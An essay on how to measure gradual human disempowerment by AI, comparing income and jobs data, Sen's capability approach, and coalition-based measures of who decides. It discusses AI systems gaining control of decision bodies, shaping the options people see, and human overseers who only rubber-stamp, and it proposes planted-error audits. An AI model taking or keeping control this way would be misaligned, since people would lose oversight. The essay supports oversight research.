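# Measuring human disempowerment by AI through lost capabilities rather than resources

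## What disempowerment means and what there is to measure

Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea as a contrast to the more familiar scenario in which AI systems, or people using them, seize power abruptly. In this account, firms, governments and households hand work to machines for ordinary reasons, and people end up with little say over where their societies go, though they may grow richer. No one has to plan this outcome.

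Ordinary economic statistics may not register a loss like that, so what to measure is an open question. One answer comes from the capability approach, a school of thought in economics and philosophy that judges how people are faring by what they are able to do and be. Whether this is a good answer depends on what exactly people would lose.

### The gradual disempowerment thesis

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, cultures and states currently give people what they want tolerably well, partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But people also steer them without meaning to, because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. Firms have to pay workers, who then spend their wages on things people want. A creed or custom needs followers, so one that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. In the United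 States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and payment for labour has taken around 60% for over a century, so most of the economy depends on people as both buyers and workers.

The paper's main concern is the loss of this unintended steering, which is easy to overlook and which nobody has ever seen a society without. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to harder ones. AI that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive work would leave them nowhere to move. People would no longer be needed and would lose much of their leverage, and states would have less reason to look after citizens whose taxes they can do without. Firms and countries that held back from using AI would lose ground to those that did not. Fixing a problem in one area would also strain another. If the state redistributes the profits of AI, for example, households keep their incomes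 but come to depend on the state's goodwill. People would end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

Every step in this scenario is conditional, and the assumption that people will put up with it is perhaps the weakest. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback in such scenarios runs only one way, with each loss making the next more likely and hardly anyone organising or fighting back. He finds this implausible on historical grounds. The objection seems right as a criticism of the scenario as a forecast, but it weakens the case for measurement less, and may even strengthen it. Jedlička stresses that people respond more to their interpretation of a change than to the change itself, and he notes that economic indices can help to bring about what they describe. People would also interpret a credible measure of lost influence,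 and this could prompt the resistance he expects.

### Relative and absolute loss

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep or increase their wealth while their share of economic influence shrinks. Wages fall towards zero as a fraction of GDP, but dividends, redistribution or a basic income keep households comfortable, and growth looks excellent. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

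The paper applies the same distinction to culture and the state. Human art might flourish as a small part of a culture that machines mostly produce, much as many Indigenous cultures in North America today are lively but marginal. Public services might improve while elections decide less and less.

The line between the two grades is sharper in some places than in others. The definition of absolute disempowerment includes people who live like cattle on an industrial farm, with food and shelter from systems they neither understand nor influence. "Absolute" therefore covers both material want and a complete loss of say, and an instrument that detects one could easily miss the other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. The same paper scores effective human agency from 0 to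 1, and acknowledges that any score depends on value judgments about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics for the economy, culture and politics. For the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI spends without human supervision. For culture, they would compare how much widely consumed content comes from people and how much from AI. For politics, they propose, among other things, measuring the complexity of legislation as a rough sign of whether citizens can still follow it.

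Most of these indicators measure how much machines do. That is useful to know, but as the machine share rises, people may be able to do either more or less than before. The same paper lists how to distinguish AI that augments human abilities from AI that displaces human influence as an unsolved research question. Answering it seems to require measuring what people can do.

### The capability approach

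The economist Amartya Sen pioneered the capability approach in the 1970s and 1980s, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum did much to extend it, building a partial theory of justice on it. Sen (1983) explained the central idea with a bicycle in *Poor, Relatively Speaking*. A bicycle is a commodity that provides transportation. This gives its owner an ability to move about that he would otherwise lack, and moving about may give him pleasure. Sen argued that the ability comes closest to what "standard of living" means. Owning a bicycle doesn't guarantee that ability, because a disabled owner may be unable to ride. Pleasure isn't a reliable sign of it either, because a cheerful man can be happy without being able to go anywhere.

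Later writers use standard terms for this sequence. A resource is something a person holds or receives as a means to an end, such as income, wealth or access to a tool. A conversion factor is anything that determines how much the person can do with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) sorts these factors into personal ones (a bicycle's owner never learned to ride), social ones (custom forbids women to cycle) and environmental ones (there are no decent roads). A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as taking part in politics or being healthy. A capability is the set of functionings a person could really achieve and choose between. AI researchers also use "capability" for the tasks a model can perform, but "AI performance" is a better term for that.

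The word "really" in that definition distinguishes a capability from a formal right. A citizen who has no transport and whose nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away has the right to vote but not the capability. A capability is also a set, so the opportunities in it have to be considered together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a poor single parent who could hold a job or care for her children, but not both. Listing those opportunities separately would overstate what she can do.

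Sen's contrast between fasting and starving shows why measuring achievements alone is not enough. Both people are undernourished, so their functionings match, but the one who fasts could eat. *Capabilities, freedom and human development*, a Frontline essay on Sen's ideas, makes the same point with poets in garrets, who have attained their capabilities if they choose to starve but not if society forces them to. Similarly, someone who lets a model draft her letters because she prefers it may produce the same letters as someone who can no longer write them herself.

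People's desires are also an unreliable guide. Sen (1985) observed in *The Standard of Living* that people in hopeless positions learn to desire little, and that satisfying those small desires is no sign of a good life. Such desires are usually called adaptive preferences. They are awkward for the disempowerment thesis of Kulveit and colleagues, who define a well-aligned society as one that satisfies what humans want. If AI-made culture taught people to want less influence, a society that gave them less would count as better aligned. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that culture shapes preferences, and reply that one can still ask how cultural patterns affect human welfare. Answering that question requires a standard of welfare other than preference, and capabilities are a candidate.

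Sen's work on poverty also points out that falling behind others in resources can cause an absolute loss of capability. Where most families own cars, public transport may be poor, and a family without a car may be unable to get around as it could have in a poorer society. Something similar could happen under relative disempowerment. If contesting a tax bill or finding a job came to require an expensive AI agent because everyone else had one, a household with a steady income could lose the ability to do either.

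Sen's *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, his 1984 Dewey Lectures, distinguishes a person's well-being from their agency, the ability to pursue and bring about goals they value. It treats the two as perspectives on a person, neither of which can be reduced to the other. Someone who dies fighting successfully for a cause has achieved a great deal as an agent, but nothing comparable in well-being. Relative disempowerment is mostly a loss of agency, since its victims are comfortable. A capability measure that covered only nourishment, health and shelter would therefore miss it, and would have to add such things as taking an effective part in politics.

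### Four things to measure, and one translator

A person's resources, *x*, and conversion factors, *z*, together determine *Q*(*x*, *z*), the set of combinations of functionings that the person could achieve. The person ends up living one of these combinations, *b*. A researcher could look for disempowerment in four places: the resources *x*; control over decisions, meaning who sets the laws, prices and rules that determine *x* and *z*; the capabilities in *Q*; and how the person arrives at *b*, that is, whether they judge and act for themselves.

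A person can lose capabilities while her income stays the same, as an invented case shows. Ines translates German machine manuals into Portuguese. Five years ago she earned €3,000 a month from nine clients she had found on her own, and she worked with dictionaries and her own glossary. She still earns €3,000 a month, but her clients have all moved to one company's platform, where a model drafts each translation and a human corrects it. Ines corrects three times as many pages as she used to translate, at a third of the old rate. The clients accept no files from outside the platform, so she cannot find work without it. After years of correcting drafts, she also can no longer translate from scratch fast enough to make a living.

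She is no worse off by a measure of resources, because her income is steady and she has gained access to a powerful model, which is itself a resource.

Ines's control over decisions looks worse. She used to agree rates and deadlines with each client and make the final decision on ambiguous terms. Now the company sets the rates, assigns the jobs and can close her account. The loss is real but easy to exaggerate, because freelancers can rarely dictate their working conditions.

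Her aided ability, what she can do with the AI normally at hand, has grown, and she now takes on Danish manuals that she could never have attempted. But her unaided ability, what she can do when AI is unavailable, has shrunk. She still functions as a translator, but she has lost the option of being one on any other company's terms, and she keeps this job only as long as the company allows. This is dependence, meaning reliance on AI such that losing access would remove things she can now do. She lacks a secure capability, one she could count on keeping. Her clients' refusal of outside files is a social conversion factor that would have tied her to the company even if her skill had not faded.

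Whether Ines judges and acts for herself is a separate question. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines people's use of AI assistants for what it calls situational disempowerment, which means that in a given situation a person has false beliefs, makes value judgments that are not their own, or acts against their values. It does not count deference to an AI as disempowering in itself, and it describes gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural. If Ines reads every draft with suspicion and overrules the model daily, she has lost nothing by this measure. A colleague with nine loyal clients and no tie to any platform might sign whatever a chatbot gives him, errors included. He has kept his income, his options and his bargaining power, so only this measure would identify him as disempowered.

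The measures can change separately if the story changes slightly. If the translators bought the company and voted on its rates, Ines would regain some control but would be no better at translating on her own. If a rival launched an equally good model that her clients accepted, her living would be more secure, but her unaided ability would still be the same.

### No accepted metric

Apart from measures of resources, there is no standard instrument for measuring disempowerment. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a RAND report, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) write that "no widely accepted metrics exist" for tracking the erosion of human decision-making. They propose some of their own, based on counting whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds that gradual disempowerment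 also lacks a formal framework that clearly defines it, even for military systems alone.

Recent proposals for measuring the disempowerment of individuals differ over which goals should set the standard. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines an index for a person who takes advice from an AI. The index is the value the person could have attained with no adviser minus the expected value of the path they follow with one. Both values are based on the goals the person had at the outset, so a positive score means that the advice has left the person worse off by those goals. The paper sets aside the case in which the advice relationship changes the goals themselves, which is where adaptive preferences would come in. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), inspired by Sen, measures a person's power as the capability to attain a wide range of possible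 goals. This measure doesn't depend on knowing what the person actually wants, or on whether those wants have shrunk. The paper is theoretical and leaves empirical testing to a companion study.

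## The case for measuring income, jobs and wealth

Measures of resources already exist, which is a large advantage over any index that researchers have yet to build. Statistical agencies publish pay, profits and employment on a fixed calendar and by open methods, so a government would have trouble secretly making the figures look better. More fundamentally, if AI makes people's work unnecessary, they may lose leverage before they lose any skill, vote or public service, and the loss of leverage should show up in what they earn and whether firms hire them.

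Suppose a bookkeeper's work is worth €5,000 a month to her firm, which pays her €4,200. Then software that does the same work for €3,500 comes on the market. Her skills haven't changed and nobody has replaced her, but the firm no longer has a reason to pay her more than €3,500. Kulveit and colleagues expect collective pressure to weaken in a similar way. Unions lose leverage once employers have an AI alternative, and harmful industries that people would rather not work in can use machines instead.

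### Labour's share of income

The labour share is the percentage of output that workers receive as compensation. In the US nonfarm business sector it was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It had stayed between roughly 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), which reports on a speech by US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* gives 63.9% for the first quarter of 2000. The fall continued in the third quarter of 2026, when the share was 1.6% lower than a year before (in relative terms, not percentage points), according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026).

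Other definitions give different levels. Employee compensation made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total of all incomes in the economy, in the third quarter of 2026. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which this share is below half. Both series are hard to reconcile with the stable share of around 60% that Kulveit and colleagues cite from another dataset.

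A little arithmetic shows what moves the number:

labour share = hourly compensation ÷ (output per hour × price of output)

The labor share falls whenever productivity and prices together grow faster than pay. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, US hourly compensation rose 3.7% and output per hour rose 2.2%. The labor share fell 1.8%, which implies that firms' prices rose about 3.3%. The share can fall without pay falling, though in that year hourly compensation did slip 0.1% after consumer inflation.

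The labour share is a ratio, so it can reveal a loss that income alone would miss. Ines, the translator whose clients all moved to one company's platform, still earns €3,000 a month. If the platform charges clients half her old price per page and she now corrects three times as many pages, clients pay €4,500 for work that earns her €3,000. Her share of the revenue has fallen from all of it to two-thirds, which is a relative disempowerment that a resource measure detects.

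The share is hard to interpret because many things besides AI affect it. GDN Online reported in August 2026 that it had been falling for decades, and named weaker unions and globalisation among the causes. The series has fallen 11 percentage points since 2000, and about ten of those had been lost by the middle of 2025. Lost bargaining power is still lost power, whatever caused it. But if the share can fall this far without people clearly losing control over the economy, the two must be fairly loosely connected.

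### Jobs that AI can do

Researchers can link employment data more closely to AI by sorting occupations according to how much of their work a model could do. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes several efforts to match such exposure scores to employment records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, an American payroll company. Its sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper splits occupations into five groups, using GPT-4-based ratings of how far language models could automate each task.

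Total employment in the sample rose about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and it rose about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation gave a gap of 15% in the data for July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

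Firms mostly reduced young people's employment by hiring fewer of them rather than by dismissing them. The falls are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use AI to help with their own work. Base pay, which excludes bonuses and shares, has so far changed much less than employment. This doesn't fit the bookkeeper example, in which pay falls first. Employers may find it easier to hire fewer newcomers than to cut the pay of existing staff. If so, hiring figures would give an earlier warning than wages.

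It is unclear how much of this was caused by AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) stress in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that their results are descriptive. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP data do. However, a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain.

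The ADP sample is another reason for caution, because it has more large firms and AI-exposed jobs than the wider American economy, and fewer jobs in shops, hotels and restaurants. It also follows only firms that stayed in the data, although the gap remains when the researchers include firms that enter or leave. The divergence before ChatGPT was greatest around the COVID-19 pandemic, so something other than AI can evidently open such a gap. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the exposed occupations had roughly regained their pre-pandemic position by November 2022. The fall since then is therefore more than a correction. The safest reading is that entry-level hiring is a sensitive indicator, but it responds to more than AI.

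### Wealth, computing power and the tax base

If AI shifts income from labour to capital, households that own capital can expect to gain, so wages matter less to them. Barr (2026), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, reports that as of July the bottom half of American households held less than 3% of wealth, while the top tenth held 59% and the top thousandth held 15%. If the bottom half lost their wages, they would have little to live on except transfers.

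Even these figures are less reliable than they look. *聯準會：AI 投資推升經濟成長 恐加劇美國財富不均* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Barr's later remarks, puts the top tenth's share of wealth at nearly three-quarters. Wealth can't have shifted that much in four months, so the two figures must rest on different methods or data, and a trend in wealth is only worth reading within a single data series.

Computing power is arguably the form of capital that matters most here, and it is the hardest to track. Statistical agencies publish no regular series on who owns it, so Barr has to rely on an argument. Drawing on the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, he points out that data, better models and computing power all bring economies of scale. AI also speeds up the development of further AI, so the leaders' advantage may be unprecedented. But he gives equal attention to the opposite scenario, in which competition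 turns AI into a cheap commodity. According to IANS's *US* (2026), he said in November that competition had kept access relatively broad.

The tax base is the income and property that a state can tax. The share of revenue that comes from people's work matters because, according to Kulveit and colleagues, it gives the state a reason to represent workers. Total revenue could hold up even if that share fell sharply. Suppose a state taxes pay at 30% and profits at 20%, and labour receives 64% of national income, about what it did in America in 2000. The state collects 26.4% of national income, and 73% of that comes from workers. If labour's share then falls to 10%, the state still collects 21% of national income, which is more money than before if the economy has grown by half, but only 14% of it comes from workers.

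### What adoption figures count

Surveys of AI adoption count users, and the results depend heavily on whom they cover. The share of large American firms using AI rose from 33% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to a speech by Barr that Yardeni Research's *Fed Officials on AI* (2026) summarises. 方 puts the share among American firms in general at only 17% to 20% for the period from December 2025 to May 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which close to half of American workers use AI. In a Federal Reserve survey that Barr reports, 43% of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, against 10% of those with a high school education or less. A yes-or-no question also doesn't distinguish a firm where one marketing employee uses AI from a firm that has handed its purchasing to AI agents.

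Company announcements are even easier to exaggerate. According to 方, American employers announced 617,189 job cuts in the first ten months of 2026 and attributed 121,401 of them to AI, but only 1,265 of the cuts attributed to AI came in October. AI did not become less capable that month, so the count probably depends a good deal on how employers choose to explain their cuts.

Public dashboards collect numbers like these. *Tracking AI Influence*, whose stated concern is gradual disempowerment, gathers recent news and indicators of AI's influence over economic, cultural and social systems. A rise in that influence means that machines are doing more. The Stanford group's monthly dashboard instead tracks the employment results in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, so a wider gap there means that young people are falling further behind in exposed jobs.

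*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that many proposed metrics do not distinguish empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily have lost anything important, and many people would welcome it. Barr runs into the same ambiguity with his survey, where the same 10% could be good or bad news. Workers whom AI does not affect are fortunate if it mostly replaces labour, but are being left behind if it mostly makes workers more productive.

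The post proposes adding other evidence to adoption data. Researchers could interview users, ask them whether they feel disempowered, or check whether they can predict what a system will do. They could also send a human overseer cases he should flag and see whether he approves them. A reply warns that this test would mostly catch the failures its designers expect, and would miss overseers who stay silent for fear of liability. These are good suggestions, but they all require studying the people who use AI, and once researchers do that, the adoption figure is mainly useful for deciding where to look.

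The Stanford distinction between AI use that replaces tasks and AI use that complements workers addresses part of the objection using only employment data. It would not detect Ines's colleague who signs whatever a chatbot gives him, because he has kept his clients and income.

### When money can buy help

Sen's objection goes further, because it applies to every resource. Two people with the same means can have very different capabilities if their conversion factors differ. For example, Barr describes an experiment in which college-educated professionals wrote short reports and analyses, first on their own and then with AI. The AI cut the average time by 40% and raised quality by 18%. Everyone got the same tool, but the people who had done worst unaided improved the most, which narrowed the gap between participants. Barr also considers a future in which the workers who use AI most intensely,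 or can afford the best models, pull ahead. A count of who has access to AI would not distinguish between these outcomes.

Money is the most flexible resource, and it can buy help when a skill loses its value. A bookkeeper can pay an accountant or an AI agent to do the work she no longer does herself, and she can choose whether to retrain. Statisticians can also adjust incomes for people's different needs, for example by subtracting the cost of the equipment a disabled person needs to get to work. And nobody has to draw up a list of valuable activities, because people decide what they value when they spend. This argument seems right for many lost skills, such as fixing a boiler, since few people who can afford a plumber feel disempowered because they can't do it themselves.

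However, the reply depends on the money continuing to arrive. In a country where AI does nearly all the work and the labour share is 5%, the state might tax the firms that own the machines and pay every household €6,000 a month, twice what the average household used to earn. People would be richer, and while the payments lasted they could also do more. They would get better medical care and hire AI agents to deal with their landlords and tax forms.

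But households that live on government payments have little power to defend them. A strike would stop almost nothing. Households pay too little tax for a refusal to hurt the state, and firms sell mainly to each other, so a boycott would barely affect them. People could spend some of the money on lobbying, but it comes from the government they would be lobbying. If there is a one in ten chance each year that the government halves the payment, the probability of getting through ten years without a cut is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Until a cut happens, though, the income statistics look exactly as they would in a country where the chance is zero. Households could save as a precaution, but savings are property, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that states have seized property before.

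Income therefore fails the test, but a collapsing labour share, a tax base made up of profits, and wealth concentrated in a few hands would all have given years of warning. This is the strongest argument for the resource view. However, these measures serve as warnings only because work, taxes and property used to give people leverage over firms and governments, and people might find another source of leverage. A second country could have the same labour share, tax base and distribution of wealth, but also a constitution that guarantees the payment, courts that enforce it, and voters who have already thrown out two governments for trying to cut it. An economist could not tell the two countries apart from their figures for income, jobs and wealth alone. Oil states with similar revenues can differ in much the same way.

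## The case for measuring who decides

The two countries with identical income figures differ in who can decide whether the payment continues. To tell them apart, an economist would have to list whose agreement each decision needs and track whether the list changes as AI takes over more of the work.

Moon and Boudreaux have developed this idea most fully. Their model draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn members' preferences into one decision.

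### Counting coalitions

A decisive coalition is a group of decision-makers whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. On a board of five that decides by majority, any three or more members form one. *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016) defines a dictator as the sole member of a decisive coalition. A minimal coalition is a decisive coalition that would stop being decisive if it lost any member. On the board, only groups of three are minimal, because a larger group can lose a member and still have a majority.

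Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who is in them. They intend these for many kinds of decisions, so that researchers can compare domains and notice when the erosion speeds up.

Suppose the board runs a town's water supply. With five human members, it has 10 minimal coalitions of three members each (5!/(3! × 2!) = 10). The town then gives seats to AI systems, one at a time.

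| AI seats | All human | Two humans, one AI | One human, two AIs | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Every row adds up to ten, and every coalition has three members. A researcher who recorded only the number and size of minimal coalitions could not tell a board of people from a board of machines. Only the composition of the coalitions changes, and it changes unevenly with each added AI seat. The first AI seat removes six of the ten all-human coalitions, although people still hold four of the five votes.

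The step from two AI seats to three matters most. With two, the three remaining people can still win any vote if they all agree. With three, the two remaining people need an AI's vote to pass anything, including a motion to give the seats back. Boudreaux raises this difficulty in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, where he says that once AIs are in control, they would have to decide to return it. He adds that people might no longer have the skills to take over, and that removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complex. A town council that appoints the water board could step in, but then the researcher has to count the council's coalitions too.

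The table treats the AI seats as separate voters, which may overstate their independence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that three companies accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. Two seats could easily run on the same model and always vote alike.

The standard indices of voting power can show how much this matters. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) explains that they amount to the probability that a voter is decisive, meaning that the voter's choice determines the outcome. If the other four members of the board vote at random, they split two against two with probability 6/16, so each member is decisive 37.5% of the time. If two AI seats always vote alike, each of the three people is decisive only 25% of the time, and the pair of AI seats 75% of the time. With a third identical seat, the people are never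 decisive. A good record of composition would therefore list the model in each AI seat and the model's owner. One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists' views, worried that if everyone delegates to tools from the top two AI companies, the owners gain influence that nobody voted to give them.

### Three pathways and an end state

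Moon and Boudreaux call the process in the table AI enfranchisement. They distinguish it from human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part in decisions, and from agenda control, in which AI shapes the options people choose from.

Disenfranchisement can reduce the number and size of minimal coalitions even when all their members are human. If the town cuts its board to three people and leaves the remaining work to software, the number of minimal coalitions falls from ten to three, and their size falls from three members to two. Something similar may be happening in the United States, where the Department of Transportation is considering whether some AI decisions need no human oversight, according to the advocacy group Revolving Door Project. People can also lose their votes for reasons unrelated to AI. *Disenfranchisement in Spatial Voting Games* (2026) proves that some populations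 are unstable in this respect under every reasonable voting rule. A shrinking board is therefore evidence of lost control, but it doesn't show that AI is the cause.

AI enfranchisement is harder to judge than the table suggests, because an AI that votes may be voting on someone's behalf. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) argues that AI representatives might give small investors more influence in company votes and lead more of them to take part. The composition metric would show more AI voters, which would look like a loss. The paper also warns that human oversight can fade as representatives take on complex tasks, so whether the loss is real depends largely on whether investors can instruct and dismiss their representatives.

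People might also have a say in how the AI was built. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that collective decisions arise throughout the development of an AI system, and models the finished system as a rule that turns people's preferences into outcomes. If the townspeople had voted on how the water model should weigh low bills against fewer leaks, the model's seat would partly belong to them.

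Agenda control doesn't change anyone's vote. Suppose the town needs a reservoir and has twelve possible sites. Software cuts these to a shortlist of three, and the five human members of the board choose among them by majority. Counting votes gives ten minimal coalitions, all human, but only for the three sites on the list. No group of members can bring about any of the other nine, and the members may not know that these exist. Boudreaux calls this the subtlest of the pathways for that reason. The Revolving Door Project reports that US agencies already use AI tools to sort and categorise public comments on proposed rules. An official who reads the sorted version may be in much the same position as the board.

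Moon and Boudreaux deal with this by treating agenda control as a separate pathway, and they recommend evaluations that measure when AI systems shape which alternatives reach people. The coalition count can also include the shortlist. A site wins only if the software lists it and three members vote for it, so the software is in effect a sixth member whose agreement every choice requires. There are then ten minimal coalitions, each made up of three members and the software, so none is all human. In practice, this count is possible only if somebody knows that the software is drawing up the list. A researcher could take a random sample of the rejected sites and ask the board whether it would have wanted to consider them. If it often would have, the software is limiting the board's choices as well as saving the members time.

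The model also has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships* (2026) recounts that in much of the work following Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, the decisive coalitions form a filter, meaning that adding members to a decisive group leaves it decisive and the overlap of any two decisive groups is also decisive. In a finite society, one can keep taking overlaps until a single smallest decisive group remains, and its members form an oligarchy. They get whatever they agree on, each of them can block the others, and nobody else's vote matters. The decisive coalitions on a five-person board that votes by majority don't form a filter, because two groups of three may share only one person, who can't decide anything alone.

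If the three AI seats on the water board run on one model, the board has reached the end state, even though two people still attend its meetings. But a jury that must be unanimous also meets the literal condition, since its only minimal coalition is all twelve jurors. Whether a single minimal coalition is alarming depends on who is in it and whom its decisions affect.

### The AI Power Disparity Index

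Moon and Boudreaux count AI systems among the decision-makers. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes an index that covers only people and their organisations. It would track academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. Algorithms matter in the index because of what they let one group do to another.

The proposal adopts a definition of power from the political scientist Robert Dahl and a co-author. Roughly, A has power over B if A's wishes change what B does, or is inclined to do, in the direction A wants. On this view power is always power over someone, so it makes little sense to ask how much a company has in total. The index would instead describe each pair of groups in each direction, which makes twelve relationships. Each relationship has six dimensions, and the case of Ines, the translator who depends on one company's platform,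 can illustrate them:

- *Bases* are the resources A can draw on. The platform has its contracts with her former clients.
- *Means* are the ways A can use them. The platform can cut her rate or close her account.
- *Scope* is the range of B's behaviour that A can affect, such as which jobs Ines takes and when she works.
- *Degree* is how far A can change the probability of each action. If Ines works one Sunday in ten when left alone and seven in ten when the platform asks her to, the degree is 60 percentage points.
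- *Cost to A* is what it takes to exert the influence, which for the platform is next to nothing.
- *Cost to B* is what refusing would cost, which for Ines is her living.

A statistician could then combine a group's relationships into an overall profile. Kim and colleagues are cautious about this step because the dimensions may not be comparable. A government that can pass laws and a company that owns data centres have different kinds of power, and there is no obvious way to convert one into the other. They therefore want to publish the scores for each pair and a written report alongside the profiles. They do not aim to eliminate the disparities, since a government, for example, should have more power over regulation than a company.

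The index has no data yet. The proposal covers the first of ten steps that a standard handbook recommends for building an index, and experts would choose the indicators through repeated rounds of anonymous consultation. Twelve relationships with six dimensions each make 72 entries, and there would be many more if the experts separated start-ups from giant corporations. From a first look at recent trends, Kim and colleagues judge that the largest disparities are between the technology sector and everyone else, and that the technology sector is gaining.

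An index of disparities can detect power moving from one group to another, but it can miss a loss that all groups share. If AI systems do what their owners want, power that leaves the public goes to the owners, and the gap between them widens. But *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a future in which people in general lose influence, including company directors. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* points out that control isn't always zero-sum, and that several parties can lose it at the same time. If all four groups handed their decisions to systems that none of them could steer, the gaps between them might not change. The coalition model would register this loss because it gives AI systems seats of their own. The two instruments rest on different assumptions about where the power goes, and it seems wise to use both until we know.

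### Rubber-stamping

Both instruments are easier to apply to formal powers than to real ones. On paper, the British monarch belongs to every minimal coalition that can pass an act of Parliament, because a bill needs royal assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, asked in an interview with Robert Wiblin how kings who began with absolute power ended up as figureheads. A person who approves an AI's decisions can also become a figurehead, much faster than the kings did.

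Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks a system handles. These are sensible things to track, but the override rate is ambiguous. Leaving aside cases where a reviewer wrongly overrules the machine,

override rate = share of recommendations that are wrong × share of those that the reviewer catches

An override rate alone doesn't show how well a reviewer catches a model's errors. Two caseworkers in different benefits offices could each review 1,000 recommendations a week and overrule 20. One might be catching every error from a model that is wrong 2% of the time, while the other catches one in ten from a model that is wrong 20% of the time. A falling rate could mean that the model has improved or that the reviewer has stopped checking. The time available gives some indication of how thorough the review can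 be. In a 35-hour week, 1,000 files leave about two minutes for each, which may be enough to check an address but hardly enough to assess a disability.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes planting errors, which would show whether caseworkers really review their files. If an auditor slips 50 files with known errors into each caseworker's queue, a caseworker who reviews every file should catch nearly all of them, while one who rejects one file in ten at random should catch about five. The auditor also needs to check how often each caseworker rejects sound files, because the difference between the two rejection rates reveals real review. The auditor has to intercept the planted files afterwards so that no actual claimant loses a payment because of the test.

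A reviewer who catches the model's errors may still not decide the outcome. According to a reply to the same post, institutions can be slow to act on failures that people have correctly identified. If the first caseworker flags 48 of the 50 files and her managers reinstate the model's decision in 40 of those 48, only 8 of the 50 errors are corrected. The auditor has to follow each file to its final decision to find out who decides.

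Planted errors work best where there is a right answer. Nobody can plant an error in a decision about whether a town should spend money on pipes or parks. An auditor could perhaps ask council members for their priorities beforehand, give them a recommendation that conflicts with them, and see whether anyone objects. That would show whether the members are paying attention, but not whether the priorities are their own.

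The post also notes that authority and attention aren't enough. Someone who receives a remote control for the universe but doesn't know what the buttons do is not especially empowered, even though a count of coalitions would classify that person as a dictator.

### Getting what one wants without a say

The main objection to the control view is that people may lose their votes and still get what they want. Suppose AI systems take three of the five seats on the water board, and then leaks fall by half, bills go down and nobody complains. A coalition count shows that people have lost control of the board, but a researcher who measured whether people attain their goals would record an improvement. People already delegate important decisions to surgeons and central bankers without feeling diminished.

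The influence people give up is also easy to overrate. If a million voters each decide by coin toss, a single vote has roughly a 1 in 1,250 chance of deciding the election, and in most real elections the chance is far smaller. Giving up that influence for cheaper water looks worthwhile. Europe's aristocrats lost most of their political power as their countries industrialised, but many of their descendants live very comfortably.

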